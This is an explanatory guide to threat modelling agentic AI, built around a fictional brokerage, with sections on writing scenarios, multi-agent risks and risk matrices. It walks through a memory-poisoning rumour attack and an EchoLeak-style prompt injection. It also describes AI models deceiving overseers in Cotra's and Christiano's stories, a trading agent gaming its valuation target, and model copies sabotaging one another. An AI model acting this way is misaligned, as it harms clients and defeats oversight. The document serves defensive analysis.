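- What happens, and in what order?
- At which step should a safeguard stop it?
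- What harm follows?
- Who bears the harm?
- What could someone at the firm notice while it was happening?

The team can use the order of events to see where a safeguard could go, since it has to act before the next step begins. Asking who bears the harm is worthwhile because it is often someone who isn't part of the discussion, such as a client. The last question is easy to skip, but without an answer the firm may learn of the problem only when a client complains.

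A one-sentence draft can help a team get started. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) recommends an "evil user story", which copies the format product teams use for ordinary features: "As a [person], I want [thing], so that [result]." The brokerage might write, "As the owner of a thinly traded share, I want the research agent to record my rumour as research, so that I can sell to the firm's clients at a higher price."

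### The false post

Tarn Instruments is a small fictional company. Its shares cost 40p, and investors trade about £60,000 worth of them on a normal day. The scenario starts with a fraudster who wants to profit from a false rumour about the company.

Several things have to be true beforehand. The research agent reads public posts, and its notes do not record where a claim came from. The trading agent buys when a share's score reaches +4. At least 50 clients have mandates that allow shares in small companies. The compliance agent judges each order separately. The events then run as follows:

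1. Over a month, the fraudster buys 400,000 shares at about 40p each, for £160,000.
2. Early one Monday, the fraudster posts from three accounts that a larger rival is about to offer 80p a share for the company.
3. The research agent reads the posts and writes in the notebook that a bid at 80p is expected, with a score of +4.
4. The trading agent reads the note and, over two days, proposes a £5,000 purchase for each of 50 clients.
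5. The compliance agent finds that each order fits the client's mandate and approves it. The compliance officer sees none of them, because each is far below £100,000.
6. The firm's orders, £250,000 in all, push the price from 40p to 60p. The fraudster sells everything at an average of 50p and makes £40,000.
7. On Wednesday the company denies the story and the price falls back to 40p.

The 50 clients paid an average of 50p a share, so they lose £50,000 between them, or £1,000 each. Other investors who bought near the top lose money too. The fraudster has committed market manipulation by spreading false information to create a false price, and the brokerage has to explain its part to the regulator.

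Memory poisoning differs from an ordinary bad tip because the false note stays in the notebook after the denial. Unless someone removes it, the trading agent may find a score of +4 next month and buy again.

A filter for prompt injection would not help, because the posts contain a lie rather than instructions. Instead, at step 3, the firm could make the research agent record the source of every claim and cap the score at +1 for anything found only in public posts. At step 5, it could combine the running total from the STPA analysis with a rule that the firm may not buy more than a tenth of a share's usual daily trading. For Tarn that is £6,000, so the rule would block the second order.

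The next step in Schneider's method is to ask what would happen if someone bypassed each safeguard, set it up wrongly, or knew about it and adapted. If the brokerage required two posts that agree, the fraudster's three accounts would already satisfy the rule. If it required a report from the newswire, the fraudster would have to plant a story there, which is much harder.

While the scheme is under way, the firm could notice a score that jumps in a morning without any company announcement, dozens of clients buying the same obscure share, or its own purchases exceeding the share's normal daily trading. Software could watch for all three.

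### Changing the cause

The same loss can occur without a fraudster. *Threat Model Literature Review* includes an example in which a model trained to make money illegally manipulates the market. The brokerage does not train its model, but it does set targets. Suppose the head of trading judges the trading agent by the value of clients' portfolios each Friday evening. The agent already holds Tarn shares for 50 clients, and buying a few more on Friday afternoon raises the recorded value of all those shares.

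An honest mistake could also cause the same harm. Someone might share an old article, with the date cropped out, about a takeover bid for Tarn that failed years ago.

| | Attacker | Misaligned goal | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A fraudster posts a false rumour | The trading agent pursues a target for Friday's portfolio values | Someone shares an undated old article |
| How the notebook comes to mislead | The research agent records the rumour | The trading agent adds an entry that justifies its purchases | The research agent takes the article for news |
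| Who gains | The fraudster | Nobody for long, though the agent meets its target | Anyone who happens to sell that day |
| What would stop this version | Checking the sources of posts | A target that ignores price rises the firm caused | Checking the dates of articles |
| A sign of this version | New accounts and one large seller | Purchases bunched on Friday afternoons | A story that matches an old report |

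In all three versions, the firm buys more of a thinly traded stock than the market can absorb. The limit on the firm's share of daily trading would therefore help in each of them, while each safeguard in the table targets only one. A team that wrote only the attacker's version might have chosen checking posts as its only safeguard.

Schneider's template encourages that narrower view. It can cover the misaligned agent, because Schneider tells teams to treat each agent as a possible adversary, either rogue or hijacked. But in the honest error, nobody wants the outcome, and Schneider writes that a "story nobody can attach a persona to is usually not a threat". The cropped article would fail that test and still cost the clients £50,000. It is worth writing at least one version of each scenario without an adversary.

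### Forwards, backwards or from a past case

A team can write forwards from a starting event. In Schneider's method, the team lists every channel through which hostile content could enter, then follows that content through the agent's inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages to other agents. At each step, the team asks what could go wrong, which control would prevent it and what would happen if that control failed. Writing forwards suits a team that knows its system well but does not know which harms to expect. It can lead to outcomes nobody expected, but the possibilities multiply at each step, so the team has to choose which to follow.

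A team can also start from a harm and work backwards, as STPA does. Security engineers often draw the result as an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for it underneath. Some conditions are joined by "and", so the attack needs all of them. Others are joined by "or", so any one is enough. For the false post, a tree might look like this:

- Goal: the fraudster sells Tarn shares to the firm's clients at an inflated price. This needs all of the following:
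  - the fraudster owns enough shares;
  - a false claim enters the notebook, through a public post, a forged company announcement or an edit by an employee;
  - the trading agent buys enough to move the price;
  - no check stops the orders.

The firm would have to close all three routes into the notebook to block the false claim, but it would need only one limit to block the large purchases. The tree makes this easy to see, and it includes two routes that the forward version left out. However, an attack tree depends as much as STPA does on the harms named at the start, and Schneider adds that a vague goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" produces a tree that is still vague three levels down.

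The third approach is to adapt a past case. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. In Schneider's description of such attacks, hostile text enters the system, the assistant later retrieves it, the text changes the assistant's plan, and the assistant's legitimate tools send private data out. Every component works as designed. The brokerage's research agent cannot send messages to outsiders, so a direct copy of EchoLeak would fail. But if the team replaces the outgoing message with an order to buy shares, it gets a scenario close to the false post.

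A scenario adapted from a real failure relies on a mechanism that has occurred in practice. But it only varies what has already happened, so it may miss new ways that a new kind of agent could fail. For a small firm, adapting real failures is still probably the quickest way to start, followed by working backward from the worst losses to their possible causes.

### Stories about advanced AI

People who worry about advanced AI have written scenarios for years, usually about far larger harms. The Alignment Forum's *AI Risk Concrete Stories* describes the genre as narratives of possible catastrophes, often written to make abstract risks easier to understand. Two well-known examples show how hard it is to choose the right amount of detail.

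In the second part of *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined that training might produce systems that seek influence. Such systems behave well as long as good behaviour gains them influence. People see warning signs, such as an AI-run company stealing the money it manages, but by then they depend on these systems too much to stop using them. Eventually one failure sets off many others. *Threat Model Literature Review* finds the story plausible but says it doesn't specify which systems society has automated or how they go wrong, which makes the final cascade hard to judge.

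Ajeya Cotra's 2022 story is much more specific. One company uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many kinds of task, and Alex learns to look obedient while pursuing other goals. The same review praises Cotra for stating her assumptions clearly, but suggests that some details are unnecessary. For example, the company deploys huge numbers of copies at once, when it could deploy them in stages. The training method may not matter either, because any method that produced a competent, creative planner would create a similar threat.

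A scenario therefore needs enough detail for a reader to check whether each step could follow from the one before. For the false post, the necessary details include the size of the orders and the missing source in the notebook, but not the day of the week.

Workshops can help writers find the weak steps in a scenario. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) collected "vignettes", short, plausible histories of the future, partly to check that abstract views about AI could be made concrete. At a two-day online event that June, participants wrote vignettes, criticised the implausible parts of one another's and revised their own. The announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, gives sample criticisms, such as asking whether the US government would have intervened by then.

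*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a later event where participants wrote stories in five stages, ending with artificial superintelligence. In groups of three, they discussed how their own forecasts would change if someone else's story came true up to a given stage. That question is useful because it makes a reader treat the early stages as evidence about the later ones. At the brokerage, a colleague could ask themselves what they would expect next if the research agent had just given an unknown share +4.

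The organisers of these events mainly hoped to clarify the writers' views. Daniel Kokotajlo, who organised the 2021 workshop and later worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that he wanted many more people to write scenarios about AI.

### Scenarios from people outside the team

Most of these writers were specialists. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) wanted to know what other people would foresee. They asked residents of EU countries to write a story of about 300 words, with a setting, characters and a plot, on how generative AI could harm the news environment within five years. They removed stories that were off topic or probably written by a language model, which left 119: 35 from news consumers, 41 from content creators and 43 from technology developers.

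The stories described 50 specific harms, which the researchers sorted into ten themes. Worries about the quality of news appeared in nearly every story, but other harms varied by group. It was mostly news consumers who described harms to well-being, such as depression after online harassment, and none of the content creators wrote about people losing their autonomy to machines. Some writers blamed the decline in news quality on careless characters, others on competition or deliberate misuse.

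Participants in *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) could write about benefits as well as harms. Of 106 stories by people in the United States, 47 described benefits to individuals and 40 described harms to individuals. Only 5 described benefits to society as a whole, while 26 described harms to society. White participants were more likely than others to describe harms (59% against 44%), though the sample was too small for firm conclusions about groups.

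Both studies show that a list of harms depends on who writes it. Neither tested whether the stories came true. A story about a sad reader or a sacked journalist seldom explains how the AI system went wrong, so lay writers are more useful for finding harms than for explaining how they happen. The brokerage could ask a few clients to write about a bad day with an automated broker. One might describe trying to stop a sale and finding nobody to call, a harm missing from the lists the firm has used. The firm's engineers could then work out how it might happen.

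### Scenarios drafted by language models

Language models can write stories far faster than people, but their first ideas tend to cover a narrow range of harms. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) gave GPT-4 the ten themes from the earlier study and asked for ten stories on each. Of the stories on well-being, 90% discussed mental harm and none mentioned physical harm, which human writers had included. When the researchers named each of the 50 specific harms in the prompt, the model produced adequate stories for 39. It often failed on abstract harms, such as a lack of accountability, and wrote about fake news instead.

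GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so those figures probably understate what a team could get today. The remedy is still worth using because it takes little effort. The brokerage can give a model the drawing of its system and ask for a scenario for each OWASP threat in turn, which should produce a wider range of scenarios than asking generally what could go wrong.

Readers generally find stories written by language models believable. In a study by Barnett and colleagues, 234 people gave the GPT-4 stories an average of 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility. *ManagerBench* (2025), a test of how language models trade safety against practical goals, used three newer models to draft workplace scenarios. People rated the scenarios involving harm to humans 4.0 out of 5 for realism, and the control scenarios, which involved harm only to objects, 3.4.

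High plausibility ratings don't mean that the events are likely. Barnett and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite each story as if a law required clear labels on AI-generated content. In one original story, a fabricated scandal forces a candidate out of an election. In the new version, the article about the scandal carries a label, and readers pay attention to the fact-checkers. On average, raters judged the harm 0.38 points less severe in the rewritten stories, but plausibility fell by only 0.03, so they found the law softening the harm about as believable as the harm happening in full. Stories in which a safeguard works are easy to write and believe, so they aren't evidence that it works.

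The problem grows when models also do the rating. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, started with 31 possible actions against political manipulation, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. People cannot read that many stories, so the researchers used a language model to rewrite scenarios under selected combinations and another, aligned with earlier human ratings, to score the results. They then searched for combinations with a high value of

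$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$$

where $M$ is the perceived reduction in harm, $C$ is the cost as experts judged it, $D$ is public support, and the Greek letters are weights that the user chooses. They stress that $M$ measures perceived reduction, not actual reduction, and that such simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them. The OECD's *Instant scenarios*, a guide for experienced practitioners, puts the division of labour briefly: "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you."

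### The cost of detail

Every step that a writer adds to a scenario makes the whole chain less likely. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.7^5 \approx 0.17,$$

or about 17%. Each step looks more likely than not, yet the story will probably not come true.

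Readers tend to judge two events together as more likely than one of them alone, an error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 they tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would happen that year.

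The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, because any year with both events also includes a suspension. Yet the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.47% for the pair of events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension and made it easier to imagine.

Some psychologists attribute many conjunction errors to how people interpret a question's wording. Someone who sees both options side by side, for instance, might take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this cannot explain the Istanbul result, since each group saw only one statement. It then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

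Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. When the researchers asked other students how many men out of 100 fell into each group, 25% made the error. A team estimating how often its scenario might happen, a later step in threat modelling, could likewise ask how many out of 100 firms like this one would record the false rumour, and how many of those would go on to buy.

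Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. *Threat Model Literature Review* discusses a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims. The first is that people will be able to build such systems, and the last two are that the systems will permanently disempower humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. Six claims that are each about 61% likely would give the same result.

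The review objects that people are rarely willing to give a claim a probability close to 100%, even when that is justified, so multiplying the probabilities of many claims biases the result downwards. If ten claims should each get 99%, the product is about 90%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 90% ends up with about 35%. Carlsmith raised his estimate by a couple of percentage points because a catastrophe could also happen in ways that violated his assumptions.

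As with any scenario, the 17% applies to one exact chain of events, and the same harm may have other causes. If five independent chains each had a 17% chance, the chance that at least one would happen would be about 60%. A detailed story can therefore make people overestimate the chance of that story and underestimate the chance of the harm, because they forget its other causes. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns of a related problem, anchoring, in which a first estimate shapes all the later ones. Anchoring is more likely when planners rely on a single scenario.

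Christiano, who has written such stories himself, has several guesses about why concrete ones are so rare. A concrete story is almost certainly wrong, so people doubt its value and write vaguer ones instead. A reader with the right background will spot an obvious mistake, which is demoralising, and may use it to dismiss the writer's whole view. The stories are also slow and difficult to write, and it is not clear what to do with them afterwards.

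Scenarios are still worth writing because vague accounts hide their mistakes. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals turn out to be flawed when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The brokerage can test its own rules this way. Writing out the false-post scenario shows that the officer's review of orders above £100,000, which sounds like a strong defence against manipulation, would miss every order, because each is worth only £5,000.

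*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends testing a strategy against several plausible futures when forecasts are unreliable. The three versions of the Tarn story are a small example of this. The daily limit on purchases, like the phone call in the invoice example, would be worth having even if no fraudster ever bought 400,000 shares in an instrument maker.

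## Scenarios in which many agents interact

Under its new limit, the brokerage can buy only £6,000 of Tarn Instruments shares a day, too little to move the price far. But if forty brokerages follow the same rule and all buy Tarn on the same morning, they spend £240,000, four times what investors normally trade in a day. The clients of all forty may then overpay, even though every firm has kept within its limit.

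The forty firms' agents form a multi-agent system, a set of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together.

### Harm without a faulty part

A reviewer who checked the forty agents one at a time would pass them all, because each reads only what it should, uses only its own permissions and respects its limit. The harm comes from the total, which no single agent controls. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about networks of AI systems in general, noting that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm elsewhere.

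Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked agents to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that asked for a slot thirty times a second. Asking often is sensible for an agent on its own, but in one run the agents together sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

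*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, concludes that an organisation has to govern the whole system of interacting agents, because the system's failures do not break down into failures of individual agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) similarly argues that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. For instance, agents that are easy to monitor individually may be hard to monitor together.

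STPA comes closer to catching such failures than any other method the brokerage has used, but the other 39 firms lie outside the system it analyses and appear in the diagram only as arrows.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, usually at someone else's expense.

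One demonstration of miscoordination used two copies of GPT-3.5, now an old model, trained on different driving conventions. One copy learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while two copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each trained copy had learned its own rule correctly, and either rule would have worked if both had followed it.

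In one test of conflict, groups of agents shared a lake to fish, a pasture to graze or a limit on pollution. With the best of 15 language models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

Anthropic has since tested how newer models handle conflict. Researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell any copy about the other two. The copies locked one another out of their accounts and wrote programs to shut down each other's work. In most runs with two of the older models, the conflict ended by force or was never settled. Copies of the newer Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, though sometimes one copy locked the others out first.

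Hammond and colleagues illustrate collusion with the example of German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Where two stations competed, adopting the software raised their margins by 28%. This suggests that the programs learned not to undercut each other, as AI agents have also done in experiments.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are part of the problem and greater ability could make the outcome worse.

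The forty brokerages do not fit neatly into any of the three categories. The firms have no shared goal that they could fail to reach, and they have not cooperated, even tacitly. Conflict is the closest category, since all of them would do better if they all bought less, but believing the same false story could hurt them even if their goals never clashed. The taxonomy covers such cases through seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to a failure largely regardless of the agents' goals.

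| Risk factor | What it means | What it could look like among forty brokerages |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | Each firm knows its own orders but not the other firms' |
| Network effects | Errors spread along connections, or many agents depend on one source | All forty rely on one model supplier and one newswire |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours certain behaviour | Clients move to firms that bought early in past rallies, so other firms copy their settings |
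| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another's reactions | Purchases raise the price, and the rise prompts more purchases |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot rely on one another's promises | Every firm would wait an hour before buying if it knew the others would wait too |
| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Some agents write market commentary, others trade on it, and together they promote a share that nobody chose to promote |
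| Multi-agent security | Interaction makes new attacks possible | A hidden instruction spreads from one firm's published research to another firm's notebook |

The factors overlap, and the list is not meant to be complete. It is still more useful to a threat modelling team than the three failures alone, because the team can look for a factor such as a shared newswire before it knows what might go wrong with it.

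### What a multi-agent scenario has to add

The seven questions for writing a scenario still apply, but a scenario with many agents needs five more pieces of information.

The writer has to say how many agents take part, because some harms appear only above a certain number. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a simulated market built from the decisions of real language models. A single fake headline crashed it in every run with 400 agents. Real markets already have far more agents. The share-trading app Robinhood, which the paper cites, had reported more than 150,000 accounts for agentic trading by September 2026.

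The scenario should also state what the agents share, such as a model, a source of data or a supplier. Copies of a model can behave far more alike than a group of people would, so many of them can make the same mistake. When Anthropic set 30 agents to build a computer game, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

The next question is what each agent can see of the others. The brokerage's trading agent sees Tarn's price but not who is buying, so it cannot tell whether a rise comes from independent investors or from 39 agents much like itself. Similarly, it may mistake several rewrites of one news story for separate sources. Repeated rewriting can also lose or distort facts. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer factual questions from the latest version. The share of correct answers fell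 from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

The writer then has to trace the feedback loop, which is how the agents' actions change the information they later receive. In a market, this usually happens through the price.

Finally, the scenario has to name someone who could stop the harm. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can switch them off. If several organisations have agreed to common rules, whoever enforces the rules may be able to act, but no member can control the rest. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. All forty brokerages have accepted the exchange's rules, so the exchange is the natural candidate. But they also read public posts, which the exchange cannot remove.

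### Forty brokerages and one false story

The scenario starts with a fraudster who already owns Tarn shares. Forty brokerages run their agents on the same supplier's model and subscribe to the same newswire. As in the earlier version, all of them have adopted low scores for claims found only in public posts and a daily limit on purchases as safeguards. None can see the others' orders.

1. On Monday morning, the fraudster sends the newswire a forged press release saying that a larger rival will offer 80p a share for Tarn. The newswire publishes it.
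2. Within a minute, forty research agents read the story. It comes from a trusted source, so each gives Tarn a score of +4.
3. Each trading agent proposes purchases of £6,000. Each compliance agent finds that the orders fit the clients' mandates and the daily limit, and approves them.
4. The orders reach the exchange within minutes of one another. They add up to £240,000 and push the price from 40p to 60p. The fraudster sells.
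5. On Tuesday, Tarn denies the story. Forty research agents read the denial, and forty trading agents try to sell at once. With few buyers about, the price falls well below 40p.

The firms bought 480,000 shares at an average of 50p. If they sell them at an average of 30p, their clients lose £96,000. That is £2,400 per firm, which may be too little for any of them to investigate.

If the denial had come a day later, the loop would have had time to take effect. The research agents would have taken Monday's price rise as a sign that other investors believed in the bid. The daily limit would also have risen. If each firm calculates "usual" trading as the average of the last 20 days, one day at £300,000 (the firms' £240,000 plus the normal £60,000) raises the average from £60,000 to £72,000. Each firm could then have bought £7,200 on Tuesday.

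In 2000, a forged press release cut the market value of the American company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena, who cite the case, gave the same release to three current language models, each holding a position in the stock, and all three sold everything. The models came from different developers, so the forty brokerages might have acted alike even without a common supplier.

The simulation also casts doubt on whether the exchange would stop a crash. American exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast, but in 300 simulated runs with a fake headline, the pause for large stocks never started. An automatic freeze on an agent's orders and firm limits on losses, both enforced outside the language model, did prevent the crashes. These results come from a simulated market, but they give the brokerage a good reason to find out exactly when its own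 exchange would intervene.

### How correlation adds up

On most days, some of the forty firms buy Tarn while others sell, so their orders largely cancel out. This depends on the firms acting independently, and a short calculation shows how much.

Count purchases as positive and sales as negative. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of one firm's daily orders, which measures how far they typically stray from their average. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two firms' orders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. For $n$ firms, the variance of the total is the sum of $n$ separate variances, plus a term $rs^2$ for each of the $n(n-1)$ ways to pair one firm with another, counting both orders:

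$$\text{Var(total)} = ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2 = ns^2\,[1 + (n-1)r]$$

With forty independent firms, the variance is $40s^2$, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{40}\,s$, or about $6.3s$. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance is $40s^2 \times 20.5 = 820s^2$, and the standard deviation rises to about $28.6s$. The last column of the table assumes that $s$ is £2,000.

| Correlation $r$ | Standard deviation of the total | In pounds |
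|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3$s$ | £12,600 |
| 0.1 | 14.0$s$ | £28,000 |
| 0.5 | 28.6$s$ | £57,300 |
| 1 | 40.0$s$ | £80,000 |

The typical swing more than doubles at a correlation of only 0.1. At 0.5, the forty firms' net orders often come close to a normal day's trading in Tarn, though no firm trades more than before.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use the same formula for the average order instead of the total. Dividing by $n^2$ gives

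$$\text{Var(average)} = \frac{(1-r)s^2}{n} + rs^2$$

The first part shrinks as more firms join but the second does not, so the variance of the firms' average order cannot fall below $rs^2$.

To estimate this floor, they gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value, then compared the rest. The floor was about half of a single model's variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Pairs of more capable models were more alike.

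It is less clear how much a firm would gain by changing supplier. Ross and colleagues found that two models having the same developer had no significant effect, but they compared only 21 pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture. Both studies found that accurate or capable models resemble one another, so a firm that switches between leading models may gain less independence than it expects.

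Correlation between agents can also be helpful. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders in a simulated market with AI agents, the price followed the share's true value more closely, because the agents corrected the same errors together. The researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments in each round, all saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only AI agents trading, their similarity now kept prices wrong, and the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline.

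*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents followed the crowd less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. This is evidence against scenarios in which agents copy one another. It matters less for the forty brokerages, whose agents can make the same mistake without copying each other because they all received the same false information.

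### An economy of agents

Such failures are easy to imagine in share trading because orders are fast and prices are public. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine agents buying, selling and bargaining in many other markets. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade. They describe such economies by whether someone builds them on purpose or they emerge as people adopt agents, and by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is, meaning how much events on one side can affect the other.

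They expect an economy that emerges without a plan and is highly permeable, unless people change course. In the extreme case, agents would take part in the existing economy, as they do in the brokerage example, where the losses fall on clients' savings. Permeability also depends on everyone's choices, so a single firm cannot seal off the markets its agents use. A completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents need to obtain things that people want.

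In one of their examples, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. The assistants could bargain, with one giving way in return for payment in a currency made for agents. But people with more capable assistants may get better deals, and because agents can negotiate so often and so fast, small advantages could add up. A threat model of a single assistant probably wouldn't list this as a failure, since the winning assistant is doing its job well.

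Hammond and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if thousands of people have one, the restaurants are fully booked by noon and half empty in the evening. This can happen without anyone designing a market for agents.

Reid and colleagues consulted firms in several industries in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents across their business. The firms' agents could still interact by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code. A team that looks only for planned connections would miss these interactions.

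### Whether such scenarios are too open-ended to use

A small firm might reasonably object that it cannot use scenarios like these. Forty brokerages with three agents each have 120 agents and 7,140 possible pairs. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that links between agents are hard to understand, which makes cascading effects harder to predict and plan for. Tomašev and colleagues add that perhaps nobody will be able to see the state of the whole system. In some mathematical models of learning agents, behaviour becomes chaotic as the number of agents grows, so tiny initial differences lead to completely different outcomes. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in leading AI systems, but if it did occur, nobody could write out the right sequence of events in advance.

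The objection is a good argument against trying to predict the exact sequence. But without predicting anything, the brokerage can learn a lot about how bad a shared mistake could be by finding out what its agents have in common with others. It can list the models, newswires and software its agents depend on, and ask each supplier how many other brokerages use them.

The brokerage can also estimate $r$. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had models from three developers forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and compared their errors. The average correlation was 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models are now old, and forecasting errors are not the same as share orders, but the method is easy to copy. The brokerage could write fifty news stories about invented companies, some of them false, give them to its own model and two others, and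 record what each would buy. The test would take an afternoon and would show whether changing models made any difference.

This estimate is probably too high for real firms, which give their agents different instructions and hold different shares. Anthropic also expects real-world agents to vary more than those in its experiments. Better figures would have to come from live trading. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, standard measures of herding exist, but none of the studies it reviewed applied them to live trading by agents or recorded coordination between firms in a live market.

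Meanwhile, the brokerage can make some changes by itself. All three of its agents use the same model, so the compliance agent may accept the same false story as the trading agent. Anderson recommends that an agent's monitor run on a different model, ideally from a different family. The firm could also stop buying whenever the day's total trading in a share passes twice its usual level. Exchanges publish that figure, which includes trades by the other 39 firms, so the rule would respond to their trades without their cooperation. A random delay before large purchases would give the figure time to change.

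Rules that sell automatically when a price falls need more care. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that if many firms use these rules, they may trigger at the same time and make prices swing more. A rule that only blocks new purchases carries less of this risk, even if every firm adopts it.

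## Deciding which scenarios matter most

The brokerage now has more scenarios than it can act on, so it has to choose perhaps five to work on this year.

### Likelihood and severity on a grid

The most familiar tool is a risk grid, or risk matrix. The team rates each scenario's likelihood and severity, finds the cell where the two ratings meet, and reads off a priority. The brokerage might use the grid below, which is in dollars because its insurer works in dollars.

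| Chance in a year | Loss below $100,000 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Loss above $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Below 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

The best-known criticism of such grids comes from Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, who made four objections.

A grid can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose the brokerage sees a 12% chance each year that a thief will use the gateway key, with a loss of $1.1 million, and a 45% chance that the trading agent will confuse two companies with similar names, with a loss of $900,000. The grid puts the stolen key in a "high" cell and the mix-up in a "medium" one. But the expected loss (the likelihood multiplied by the size of the loss) is $132,000 a year for the key and $405,000 a year for the mix-up.

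Grids also have poor resolution. Cox found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. On the brokerage's grid, a 12% chance of losing $110,000 is rated "medium", the same as the mix-up, although its expected loss is about thirty times smaller.

The errors get worse when the likely risks are small and the unlikely ones are large. Ranking risks at random can then work better than using the grid. A simpler grid might split likelihood at 50% and losses at $1 million, and rate a risk "high" if it is above both lines, "medium" if it is above one, and "low" if it is below both.

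| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trading agent repeats an order | 70% | $100,000 | Medium | $70,000 |
| The trading agent confuses two companies | 45% | $900,000 | Low | $405,000 |
| The restricted list leaks | 5% | $1.4 million | Medium | $70,000 |

The team would leave the most expensive scenario until last. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that this mixture of frequent small risks and rare large ones is quite common.

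Cox has two other objections to the grid. First, rating the severity of an uncertain outcome takes subjective judgement, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. The false post might cost clients £50,000 or ruin the firm, and a colleague could defend a rating based on either outcome. Second, a firm cannot use the categories to decide how to divide its budget, because they leave out what each safeguard costs and how much risk it would remove.

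Grids have survived these objections because they are easy to use. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), itself a critique, lists their apparent benefits: they are simple and intuitive, they use traffic-light colours, and people turn to them when they have little or no data. A grid also gives a meeting structure, because everyone has to rate how likely a scenario is separately from how bad it would be. If the head of trading and the compliance officer put a scenario in different cells, they have found a disagreement to discuss. Cox recommends using grids with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, which is compatible with this use. The brokerage could reasonably use a grid to run its first meeting, but it shouldn't use the colours to decide how to spend money.

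### Scores for weaknesses in agents

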